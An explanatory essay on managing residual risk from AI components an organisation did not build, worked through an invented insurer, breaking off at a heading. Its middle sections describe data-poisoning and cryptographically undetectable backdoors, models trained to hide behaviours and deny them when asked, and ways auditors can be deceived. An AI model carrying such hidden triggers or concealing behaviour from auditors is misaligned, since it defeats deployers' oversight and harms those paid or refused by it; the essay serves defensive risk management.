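# Managing the residual risk of AI components an organisation did not build and cannot audit

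## What residual risk means when the component is someone else's

Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation has acted to reduce a danger. The term comes from general risk management and applies to floods and theft as well as software. It matters a good deal in artificial intelligence because most organisations that use AI do not build it. They rent a language model from one company, download a second model from a public repository, connect both to their email and accounts with software from a third party, and are then responsible to their own customers for what the combined system does.

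An inherited component is a model, dataset, tool or service that someone else built and an organisation uses in its own system. The provider is the party that makes or hosts it, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it and bears the local consequences. A deployer can seldom rebuild an inherited component or inspect it fully. It can still decide what the component may access or change, limit the damage when it fails, monitor its behaviour and keep a replacement ready. The practical question is how much risk remains after those measures and whether anyone should accept it.

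### Basic terms

*Framing Risk* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how bad its consequences would be. It is part of an AI risk framework that NIST is now revising. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to calculate exposure, multiplying the total loss if the event occurs by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of losing 50,000 euros is an exposure of 5,000 euros.

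Inherent risk is the risk before management does anything to alter it. For an inherited component, this is the risk of using it before the deployer applies any control of its own. Safeguards the provider built in count as part of the component. *Control*, from the European Union's railway agency (ERA), reproduces the ISO 31000 definition of a control as a measure that maintains or modifies risk. According to a note in the standard, controls may not always have the effect their owners intended or assumed. Residual risk is what is left after the controls. NIST's glossary entry *residual risk* lists three wordings of this definition, which differ only in whether they subtract security measures, countermeasures or "risk responses".

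Risk tolerance is an organisation's readiness to bear residual risk to achieve its objectives, and the law may set part of it. Risk acceptance is a named person's recorded decision to operate with a stated residual risk. Quinn and colleagues list four possible responses to risk: accepting it, transferring it (through insurance, for instance), mitigating it with controls, and avoiding it by not undertaking the activity.

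The sample risk register from Quinn and colleagues includes the risk that somebody leaves a portable computer full of digital designs in a taxi. It scores the likelihood at 0.8 and the impact at 0.7, for an exposure of 56%, and budgets $275,000 for disk encryption, remote tracking and backups. These measures reduce the impact but leave the likelihood about the same, because people will still leave computers in taxis, but the finder will have a locked machine and the firm will have a backup of the designs. The residual risk is the cost of the hardware, a lost day's work, and some chance that the owner had switched the encryption off. If the firm is willing to bear that, the risk is within its tolerance, and the firm accepts it once a manager signs for it. Quinn and colleagues still want somebody to keep measuring accepted risks, since they can exceed the firm's tolerance again.

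The likelihood and severity of harm are both uncertain for an AI component that someone else built, whereas they are easier to estimate for a laptop, whose function is well understood. NIST points out that the developer may measure risk differently from the deployer, may not disclose how it measured, and may never have considered the deployer's particular use. It also warns that failure to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is high or low. A deployer without evidence therefore faces a wide range of possible losses and has no more reason to assume the lowest than the highest.

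### An insurer's system, layer by layer

The example here is an invented insurer with illustrative figures. It handles 200,000 claims a year, or 800 per working day, and pays out an average of 1,500 euros per claim, so about 1.2 million euros passes through its claims system each working day and 300 million each year. The insurer wrote the claims application itself and put three inherited components inside it. A downloaded document classifier sorts incoming papers into types such as invoices, medical reports and police reports. A hosted language model, which runs on its provider's computers, reads each file and drafts a decision and a letter. A third-party connector lets the system send email and issue payment instructions.

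*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) observes that each party to such an arrangement can generally see and control only what it manages itself. For the insurer, that works out roughly as follows.

| Layer | What the insurer sees | What it can change | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims application | Its own code, and in principle the open-source packages underneath | Instructions to the model, business rules, order of steps | Any feature or package |
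| Hosted language model | Inputs, outputs, the provider's documents | Its own instructions and the settings on offer | Particular tasks and data, or the whole service |
| Weights of the hosted model | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, short of leaving the provider |
| Weights of the downloaded classifier | Every number in the file | Version, further training, where it runs | Any update |
| Training data of both models | Whatever the providers publish | Nothing already used | Only the model as a whole |
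| Connector | Its permissions, and the calls it makes to the insurer's systems | Permissions and credentials | Single permissions, or the connector |

The further down the supply chain a component sits, the more the insurer has to give up to refuse it. The insurer can decline a single feature at the top, but to refuse a dataset at the bottom it has to decline the whole model trained on it.

The top layer is less transparent than it looks. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, measured a reference set of 48 open-source projects of the kind that firms combine into AI systems. The set declares 4,664 direct dependencies, which pull in 11,508 packages, for a total of about 392 million lines of code.

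A provider can make a silent update by replacing the hosted model without changing the product name or telling the deployer. Cesarano and Monperrus cite an early and much-repeated measurement in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. The deployer can roll back its own instructions and filters but cannot restore the old model. Providers that sell dated versions reduce this problem for as long as they keep those versions running.

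A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine what it produces. The insurer cannot see the hosted model's weights, but it has the classifier's in a file that it can copy and freeze. Holding a model file carries its own risk. In February 2024, researchers disclosed about one hundred models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them.

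The training data behind a model's weights can also derive from earlier models and datasets. In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) traced 15 model families by hand and recorded 1,161 datasets, models and other artifacts with 2,778 dependencies among them, some of them nine steps removed from the finished model. Flaws can pass through these dependencies. The researchers found in Claude 4's technical report that Anthropic had inadvertently trained an initial version of the model on false statements generated by Claude 3, and that the newer model then produced the same falsehoods. Customers could not have prevented this, and few could have traced the falsehoods to their source.

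Connectors and tools sit beside this stack and turn a model's output into actions. The insurer can read a connector's list of permissions but cannot see the maker's servers or its suppliers. Early in 2026, attackers exploited a compromised dependency in the build process of LiteLLM, a library that passes requests to models, and published a release that stole users' cloud credentials. Even an organisation that had carefully vetted its model could have lost its credentials this way.

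The layers can also fail in combination. Neumann and Singh describe a hypothetical case in which an employee tells a workplace chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, a language model responds accordingly, and a passing complaint becomes a formal report. The insurer's system has the same structure. The classifier files a repair quotation as an invoice, the language model treats it as proof of a cost, and the connector pays. Each step looks reasonable given the one before, so assessing the three components separately could miss the loss.

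### Components that arrive without a purchase

The table assumes that the insurer knows which AI components it uses. An inventory is the obvious first step. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) offers a taxonomy for listing the data sources, models, agents and services behind an organisation's AI, and it is intended for critical uses that include insurance. But inventories become outdated, partly because suppliers add AI to products that the customer approved long ago.

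In a webcast that SC Media reported, Joshua Marpet and Demi Ben-Ari described how AI can enter a product without the customer assessing it. A supplier passes its yearly security assessment, then some months later adds an AI function through a routine software update. The customer's procedures require a new assessment only for a new product, so nobody assesses the update. For example, the insurer's document archive might gain a summarising assistant in a spring update and start sending claimants' medical reports to a model that is not on any list. That model may belong to a supplier of the supplier, with whom the insurer has no contract.

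Ben-Ari co-founded Panorays, which sells software for managing supplier risk, and SC Media's account gives no count of how often this happens. The mechanism is still plausible, and the speakers' remedy does not depend on its frequency. They propose reassessing when a feature, a permission or a data flow changes, and assessing each product separately, since one supplier may sell several with quite different access to data.

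### Cannot assemble and cannot audit

People who call an AI component a black box often confuse being unable to build it with being unable to audit it. Building or rebuilding a component requires data, computing power and skill, while auditing it requires access, a legal right to examine it, a reliable method and time.

The insurer can neither build the hosted language model nor audit it. Only a small number of organisations train such models from scratch, and the provider does not release the weights. For each of the other components, only one of these limits applies.

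The insurer's own programmers could probably write a connector to email and payments, but the insurer cannot audit the one it bought because it has no access to the code or servers. It might solve this by negotiating a right of inspection or by paying its programmers to write a replacement.

The classifier is a harder case of the same kind. Its weights are open, so access and legal right are no obstacle, and the insurer could train something comparable with its years of sorted claims files, but it has no method for auditing the classifier. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish symbolic artifacts, such as scripts and configuration files, whose behaviour a reader can work out from the contents, from trained artifacts, whose behaviour nobody can infer by inspection. A hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file) can confirm that the insurer has the file the provider published, but not how the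 provider made it. With ordinary software, an outsider can sometimes rebuild the program from its source and compare fingerprints. This check doesn't work for the classifier because training does not repeat exactly. Processors add numbers in varying order, and the tiny rounding differences compound over millions of steps. Two runs of the same procedure therefore yield different weights, so a mismatch would not show that the provider used a different procedure.

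*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) proposes reconstructing a model's missing ancestry from its configuration files and repository tags. This would help the insurer learn where its classifier came from, but not how it will behave. Training its own classifier would lower the chance of inheriting a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The insurer still could not fully verify how that classifier would behave.

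The reverse case, a component that an organisation can audit but could never build, is easiest to find outside machine learning. Suppose an industry association publishes a fraud score consisting of twenty rules derived from forty million claims. No single insurer could gather that data, but any of them can read the rules and calculate the score for any claim by hand. Among large models, the closest example is OLMo 3, whose developers document how it was built unusually well. Hong and colleagues mapped 681 artifacts and 1,357 dependencies behind it. A deployer can trace how the model was built, though it could hardly repeat the process. After auditing that history, it would still have to test the model's behaviour.

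Lack of time may be the most common excuse for not auditing, even though it sounds like the weakest. Anyone can read all 392 million lines of code in the reference set, but an engineer who read 2,000 lines a day would need nearly 800 years to finish. The insurer's application would use only part of that software, but reading even a twentieth of it would take about 40 years.

It helps to know whether the insurer lacks time, access or a method for auditing the component. More staff would provide time, and a better contract may provide access. For trained components, the insurer would still be unable to do the audit after paying for both, because the method it needs does not exist.

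### Upstream assurance and residual controls

Upstream assurance is evidence about how a component was made and how it behaves, which the deployer gets from the provider or by inspecting the component before use. It includes test results, documentation, certificates and scans of a downloaded file. A residual control is a measure the deployer applies around the component because that evidence is incomplete. There are three kinds. A deployment restriction limits the tasks, data, tools and authority a component has in normal operation. Containment limits the damage once the component has failed or misbehaved. Monitoring tracks the component in use so that somebody notices if it fails or misbehaves.

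The insurer might restrict the connector to paying into a bank account already on the policy. It might contain a failure with a switch that immediately revokes the connector's credentials, and monitor the connector by comparing payouts with the usual pattern every day.

In the exposure formula, assurance improves the deployer's estimate of the probability of failure, but it changes the probability itself only if the deployer acts on the evidence by rejecting the component or having it repaired. Restrictions and containment mostly reduce the loss, as encryption did for the laptop, and they work even if nobody understands why the component failed. They also stay useful for longer, because a limit on payments still applies after the provider changes the model's weights, whereas a test report covers only the version tested.

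Gözüküçük-Ugurlu, in *The hidden fragility of AI supply chains*, remarks that legal teams take comfort from stronger indemnity clauses while deeper dependencies go unexamined. An indemnity transfers part of the cost of a failure, but it provides no evidence about the component and does not prevent the failure. Quinn and colleagues note that some consequences, such as the loss of customers' trust, cannot be transferred.

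Residual controls can make a model less useful as well as safer, for example by barring it from handling payments. They also stop some harms better than others. If the language model undervalues the claims of one group of policyholders, every payment still stays under the limit and goes to the right account, and the daily total may even look better than before. The insurer would have formally accepted that residual risk, but the policyholders would bear the loss.

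## What upstream evidence can and cannot settle

Before the insurer deploys its three components, it can gather upstream evidence including file fingerprints, lists of what each component contains, the providers' documents, perhaps an auditor's report, and its own test results. Each of these bears on a narrow question. A buyer can mistake a good result on one question for a result on another, for example by treating a valid signature on a model file as a sign that the model is safe.

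### Files and their origin

A matching hash confirms only that the insurer has the classifier file its maker published. A valid digital signature also shows that the holder of the maker's secret key released the file. The maker signs the file with that key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Neither check would reveal tampering with the training data or the weights before publication. Eight national cyber agencies (Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) give the same warning about datasets in the supply-chain guidance they last updated in March 2026.

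The malicious models on Hugging Face could run code because some common formats for saving a model can carry instructions as well as numbers. A safe format holds only the numbers. The agencies recommend safe formats wherever possible and say that they rarely have significant drawbacks. The insurer should still scan the whole package, because malware can also arrive in an installation script or in the code that prepares documents for the model, and attackers can hide pieces of it among the weights, where ordinary antivirus software may not look. A safe format does not protect against a backdoor, because a backdoor consists of ordinary weights, which the format stores unchanged.

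None of these checks applies to the hosted language model, since the insurer never receives a file.

### Inventories and model documents

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, including its datasets, licences, known limitations and links to outside sources. It is most useful after someone discovers a problem with one of the model's inputs. If researchers find that somebody has tampered with a dataset, for example, a deployer with good AIBOMs can quickly look up which of its models used that dataset.

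Good AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) are scarce. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined how much of the necessary information public model repositories supply. The AIBOMs generated from these repositories had all of the required structure but only limited documentation of the AI itself. The insurer could therefore hold an AIBOM that passes a format check but doesn't name the documents used to train its classifier. Even a full list is only a statement by whoever compiled it.

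Large providers' documentation is uneven too. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores major AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 recorded in 2023, the index's first year. Whether a company releases its models' weights is a poor guide to how much it discloses. Among developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which are among the most influential, averaged 30.

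The score measures disclosure. It also reflects effort to some degree, because companies that wrote their own transparency reports and engaged more with the index scored considerably higher. A provider with 80 points may sell a worse model than one with 30. The insurer can use the index mainly to see what other providers have disclosed, and then ask its own provider for the same.

### What European law entitles the insurer to

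The insurer has a right to some documents if its hosted model is a general-purpose model on the EU market. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the model's provider to publish a summary of the training content and to give certain information to "downstream providers", the firms that build the model into their own systems. The insurer is a downstream provider because it wrote the claims application, although it is also the deployer.

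In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's compliance and software teams and compared what the Act gives regulators with what it gives downstream providers. Regulators can obtain the documents listed in Annex XI, which include a detailed specification of the model and its training, with the reasons for the main design choices. Downstream providers get the documents listed in Annex XII, a strict subset with high-level information on the model, its development and the origin of its data. Model providers may also withhold trade secrets. An EU Code of Practice adds a standard form for recording a model's intended purpose, known limitations and integration requirements, but signing the code is voluntary and the form largely keeps the same division between regulators and downstream providers.

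The public training summary might show that the provider used news sites and public forums up to a certain date. This would help the insurer judge whether the training data is likely to include much about medical correspondence. The summary would not show whether somebody had altered a particular page on one of those forums.

A contract could narrow the gap. Article 25(4) calls on the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the maker needs to comply with the Act. The article also encourages the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models, to recommend voluntary model terms, but Punzi and colleagues found that it had not yet published any. Until it does, the insurer has to rely on its bargaining power, which is probably slight against a large model provider. The insurer would also have to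 establish that its claims system counts as high-risk. The classifier and the connector are not general-purpose models, so Article 53 provides no information on either.

### Quarantine and the insurer's own tests

The agencies advise organisations to quarantine outside data on a dedicated, isolated system, run automated tests for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks, and move the data to internal systems only once it passes. The insurer can handle the classifier in the same way. For models, the agencies recommend checking the file on arrival, testing performance at the start and periodically afterwards, keeping a register of approved versions, and testing each new version. They also caution that the reference data must itself be sound, because a comparison with poisoned data is worthless.

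Suppose the insurer runs the classifier and the language model on 3,000 randomly chosen settled claims and finds no serious errors. By a standard rule of thumb, zero failures in *n* trials puts the failure rate below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, or 0.1% here. On 200,000 claims a year, there could still be up to 200 serious errors, or 300,000 euros lost if each one wastes an average payment. No provider document could replace this result, because only the insurer has these claims.

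The bound holds only as long as future claims resemble the sample. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, drew up requirements for this kind of assessment from 74 publications and presented them to 128 practitioners. They say a robustness claim must specify the component, the acceptable behaviour and the conditions, because evidence gathered under one kind of change does not establish robustness under another. A classifier that handles crooked scans may fail on phone photographs. The evidence also goes out of date when the model or the incoming data change, and detecting a silent update requires monitoring. The practitioners' comments added one requirement to those from the literature, covering external components and supply-chain dependencies.

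Testing on random samples cannot reveal a trigger that the samples do not contain. If no past claim contains the trigger, the insurer could rerun all 200,000 of last year's claims and learn nothing about it.

### How few documents it takes

The chance that a model contains a backdoor depends partly on how hard it is to plant one. Earlier work assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model means an impractical quantity of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

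They trained language models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained every size on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each pairing a trigger phrase with gibberish. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, for a total of 72.

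A model with a successful backdoor wrote normally until it met the trigger, then produced gibberish. The researchers measured this by the rise in perplexity, a number that grows as text becomes less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as success. They saw no successful attacks with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, the backdoor worked at every model size and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training, even though the largest models had read more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

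This makes it hard to find poison by inspecting the data. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the clean ones were about as long, the largest model's 260 billion tokens would make up about 155 million documents. An auditor who read 10,000 of them, chosen at random, would then have about a 1.6% chance of finding a poisoned one. The insurer has only a summary, so it cannot read any of the documents.

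The experiment differs from the insurer's problem. Its backdoor produced gibberish, which is a nuisance rather than a theft, and the researchers chose it because they could measure it during training. Commercial hosted models can be far larger than 13 billion parameters, so applying the result to them is an extrapolation. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. But the absolute number of poisoned examples was again what mattered when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model (trained it further on a smaller dataset) to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, the model still refused them.

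### Searching a finished model

An auditor who cannot read the training data can still query the model. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, several teams searched a model for an objective that its trainers had hidden, and the team without access to the training data failed to find it. That team could not inspect the weights either, so the exercise does not show which restriction hindered it more.

Conmy, Bowman and colleagues (2026) provide a broader test in *AuditBench*. They built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained the models not to confess when asked. They then had an AI agent investigate the models with various tools. Tools that examine a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent performed best with tools that only query the model, especially when other models supplied a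 wide variety of prompts. Holding the classifier's weights may therefore give the insurer less of an advantage than it would expect.

Success also varied greatly with how the behaviour had been trained into the model. The agent succeeded more often with models trained on synthetic documents than with those trained on demonstrations of the behaviour, and better training against discovery made the audit harder still. The auditor of an inherited model doesn't know which of these cases applies, so it is hard to say how much a search that finds nothing should lower the estimated risk.

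### Backdoors beyond the reach of testing

Immature tools may explain these failures, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some cases better tools would not help. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it make a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it. The bank checks the classifier's accuracy on its own data and finds nothing wrong.

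An honest training procedure produces a classifier *h*, while a dishonest one produces a classifier *h̃* and a key. Given any input *x*, the holder of the key can quickly compute a nearby input *x′* to which *h̃* gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish *h̃* from *h* appreciably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient here if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

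If the bank can only query the classifier, the theorem covers any classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. Roughly, the company adds a hidden check that changes the answer when the input contains a valid signature. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the classifiers with and without the check differ. The insurer, too, can only query its hosted model.

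The theorem is much narrower if the bank also holds the weights and the training data. In that case the company follows the prescribed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The proof covers two simple kinds of model built on random features. It assumes that certain mathematical problems, some of them used in modern encryption, have no efficient solution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that these networks are far from large trained models because they have a single layer and draw their weights from a known random distribution. Other researchers have extended the idea to language models, but their construction relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs that is still impractical.

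*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) has since closed part of that gap. It shows how a trainer can plant a backdoor in a large class of deep feedforward networks, in which data passes through many layers in one direction. The backdoored networks are statistically close to honestly trained ones even for someone who sees every weight, so more computing power would not help to tell them apart. Whoever holds the backdoor's key can find very different inputs that the network maps to unusually similar outputs, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody else can do so efficiently.

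Attackers who work only by poisoning data have no such protection. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model solely through the labels on poisoned examples. If a training procedure can learn the trigger rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

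The defender in this argument has the model's weights and a set of inputs known to trigger the backdoor. The insurer has no such inputs before an incident and never has the hosted model's weights. The result also doesn't cover a trainer who writes the backdoor into the weights or manipulates the random numbers, the methods used in the earlier proofs. Still, the result gives the insurer a good reason to keep the files of claims that went wrong.

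All these theorems concern what a malicious trainer could do. They provide no estimate of how many trainers are malicious. The insurer has no particular reason to suspect the maker of its classifier, but it cannot rule out malice by testing the classifier more thoroughly.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that never looks for the backdoor. It compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Its example is a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers (wrapping around at a fixed limit, as a clock does) but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs.

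To compute *x* + *y* reliably, the user picks a random number *u* and runs the program on *x* + *u*, on *y* − *u*, and then on the sum of those two results, so that *u* cancels out. Each of the three runs has a 15% chance of error, so an attempt fails less than half the time, and the majority answer over many attempts is almost certainly right. An attacker who had corrupted the program's answer for that particular *x* and *y* would gain very little, because the user hardly ever submits them together.

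The method requires no access to the weights, and it works however well the attacker has hidden the backdoor. But it requires the correct answers to follow a regular pattern. The proofs cover answers close to a linear or polynomial function, or to something like a shallow decision tree. If the insurer used a model to estimate repair costs from hours and parts, the method might apply. Nobody knows of such a pattern for telling an invoice from a medical report, so the method cannot clean the classifier.

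The agencies suggest pruning a model or training it further before use. This is more practical and may remove some backdoors, but it is not guaranteed to work. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that their signature-based backdoors can survive further training.

### The case for independent audits

Advocates of auditing could accept all of this and reply that the deployer is the wrong party to check. An auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement can read internal records, interview staff and, in principle, watch the training, when tampering may still leave traces. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes this case for auditing the companies that build the most capable models. Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate such models, but the paper lists what auditors could still miss at each of its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

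| Level | Time and access | Auditors could detect | Auditors could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
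| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, training data and staff | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception through compromised monitoring or collusion; compromised hardware supply |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; unannounced inspections and hardware checks as well | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

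Only AAL-1 was achievable when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026, and few audits had reached even that. Most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary customer. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. They roughly estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Nobody is likely to spend that on auditing the maker of a free document classifier, so for the foreseeable future the insurer can expect audit evidence about its hosted model at most.

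An AAL-2 report would probably be the best evidence the insurer could get about its provider's care and candour, but the findings would concern the provider's system rather than the insurer's. Brundage and colleagues warn that changing a model's instructions, filters or connected tools can change its risk. An auditor who found that the model behaved well in a chat window would not have examined it with a connector that pays out money. Brundage and colleagues also want every report to state its assumptions and to lapse when those no longer hold. The insurer should at least ask which version the auditors examined, when, and at what level.

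Auditors are also limited by gaps in existing methods. Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in the best available alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as intended) among the uncertainties that remain even at AAL-3. Auditors who receive the weights of a finished model but did not observe its training are no better placed than the bank with its loan classifier.

### A gap register for the insurer

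The insurer can use a gap register, with one line for each question, to record what its evidence doesn't settle. Every unknown in the third column needs either a control in the fourth or a named person who accepts it. The sample below shows the register if the insurer has done the checks described above and found no serious errors in its test on 3,000 claims.

Some of the controls are weaker than others. Cutting off the classifier's internet access reliably stops malware from sending data out, but rechecking a sample of claims will reveal a large bias against one group of policyholders much sooner than a small one.

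| Question | Evidence the insurer has | What stays unknown | Control that must cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the classifier file the one its maker published? | Matching hash, valid signature | Whether somebody altered the model before publication | Restriction: the classifier can label documents but cannot start a payment |
| Does the classifier package contain malware? | Safe file format, scan in quarantine | Malware that the scanner does not recognise | Containment: an isolated machine with no internet access and no credentials |
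| Does the classifier have a backdoor? | Test on 3,000 settled claims | Its response to any trigger absent from those claims | Restriction: no payment on the strength of the classifier's label alone |
| What did the hosted model learn from? | Public training summary, Annex XII documents | The individual documents, and whether any were poisoned | Restriction: a staff member approves any payment above a set amount |
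| Is the hosted model still the version the insurer tested? | The provider's version label | Silent updates | Monitoring: the same test claims, rerun at intervals |
| Does the hosted model undervalue some groups' claims? | Comparison with past decisions by staff | Bias that past decisions share, or that appears only in new kinds of claim | Monitoring: staff reassess a random sample without seeing the model's draft |
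| Who can reach the insurer's systems through the connector? | List of permissions, the maker's security report | The maker's servers and its suppliers | Restriction: payments only to the account on the policy. Containment: a switch that revokes the connector's credentials |
| Are the model provider's safety claims true? | An AAL-1 audit report, if one exists | Concealment, and anything the provider has changed since the audit | Containment: a switch that takes the model out of the claims process and returns its work to staff |

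## Estimating the remaining risk and deciding whether to accept it

The gap register lists what the insurer does not know. To decide whether to go ahead, the insurer also has to estimate what that could cost. For ordinary errors, four numbers are enough:

*expected loss per year = uses per year × rate of serious error × share of errors not stopped × loss per error*

The insurer's test on 3,000 settled claims found no serious errors, but the true error rate could still be 0.1%. At that rate, its 200,000 claims a year would include 200 serious errors, costing 300,000 euros. If staff checks and payment rules stop 75% of these errors before any money is paid, the other 50 get through and the residual loss is 75,000 euros a year.

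The insurer also needs evidence for the 75%, which it could get by planting 100 wrong drafts among the real ones and counting how many its controls stop. If they stop 75, the true share probably lies between 65% and 83%, which puts the residual loss between 51,000 and 105,000 euros. Staff who know about the test will be more alert than usual, and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the insurer should assume a loss towards the upper end of that range.

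The average payment is only a rough proxy for the loss per error, because mistakes may cluster in large, complicated claims, where a single one could cost 20,000 euros. The insurer also has to include what policyholders lose when the model rejects a valid claim. Otherwise, the formula will count underpayment as a benefit.

### The rule of three

The 0.1% comes from the rule of three, which estimates the upper bound as 3/*n* when *n* claims produce no serious errors. This assumes that each claim has the same chance *p* of producing a serious error, independently of the others. The chance that *n* claims produce none is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.1% and *n* is 3,000. If the true rate were higher than 0.1%, a clean test would be less likely still, so 0.1% is called a 95% upper bound.

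The general rule follows from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms, which gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

The true error rate could be much lower than the bound. If the insurer had thought every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely before the test, its expected rate afterwards would be 1/(*n* + 2), or 0.033%. At that rate, there would be 67 errors a year instead of 200, and the residual loss would be 25,000 euros instead of 75,000. But the starting assumption is arbitrary, and an insurer that wants to know whether it can bear the loss should use the upper bound.

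One serious error in the 3,000 claims would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*. The insurer would then have to allow for 316 errors a year, costing 474,000 euros before controls. After correcting the fault, it would have to test on 3,000 new claims, because it would have fitted the correction to the original ones.

Tighter bounds quickly become expensive. To get the bound down to 0.01%, the insurer would need 30,000 tests with no errors. If a person took ten minutes to check each result, that would be 5,000 hours of work, or about three people for a year. Stopping more of the errors may well be cheaper.

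### When the estimate fails

The rule of three is valid only if the tests are independent, they resemble future claims and the component stays the same. An organisation cannot safely assume any of these for an inherited component.

The first assumption is that the test claims are independent. Suppose the 3,000 claims came in equal numbers from 100 garages, each with its own invoice template, and the classifier handles a given template either always correctly or always wrongly. The insurer has then in effect run only 100 tests, and the bound rises to 3%, which is 6,000 claims and 9 million euros a year before controls.

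Future claims may also differ from past ones. Next year, one claim in ten might arrive as phone photographs, which the test did not include. If the system makes a serious error on 5% of those, the 1,000 errors would cost the insurer 1.5 million euros without controls. Even if the controls still stop 75% of the errors, the insurer would lose 375,000 euros on the photographs alone, five times its original estimate.

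After a silent update, the insurer has 3,000 clean tests of a model it no longer uses. The new version will often behave much like the old one, so the old results still provide some evidence, but the insurer can't tell how much. Strictly, *n* is zero for the new version until the insurer reruns the tests.

A backdoor makes the estimate more unreliable than any of these. An attacker who knows the trigger decides how often it appears, and can leave it out of every claim for a year and then put it into 300 claims in a week, so there is no steady rate for a test to measure. The other numbers in the formula become unreliable too. The attacker will pick expensive claims and design them to get past the staff, but the insurer measured its 75% on honest mistakes.

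For failures of this kind, the insurer has to use maximum loss instead of probability. Maximum loss is the most the component could do before somebody stops it, assuming that it behaves as badly as its access allows. Without payment limits, the starting point is the 1.2 million euros that pass through the claims system each working day. The insurer has no evidence for choosing a probability to multiply this by, and the expected loss would be 12,000 euros with a 1% chance per year but 600,000 with a 50% chance. It can still ask whether it could afford to lose 1.2 million euros and, if not, which limits would reduce that loss.

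Nobody has records from which to estimate how often document classifiers contain backdoors. Businesses have long records of employee fraud, so they can estimate its frequency and need not plan as if every employee who could rob them will. Even with those records, they set payment limits and require second signatures.

A better objection is that maximum loss treats a far-fetched failure the same as a likely one, and that insisting on a maximum of zero would rule out most useful systems. But the insurer can use expected loss for ordinary errors and, for failures whose frequency it cannot estimate, set a maximum above zero that it could afford to lose.

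### Composite risk scores

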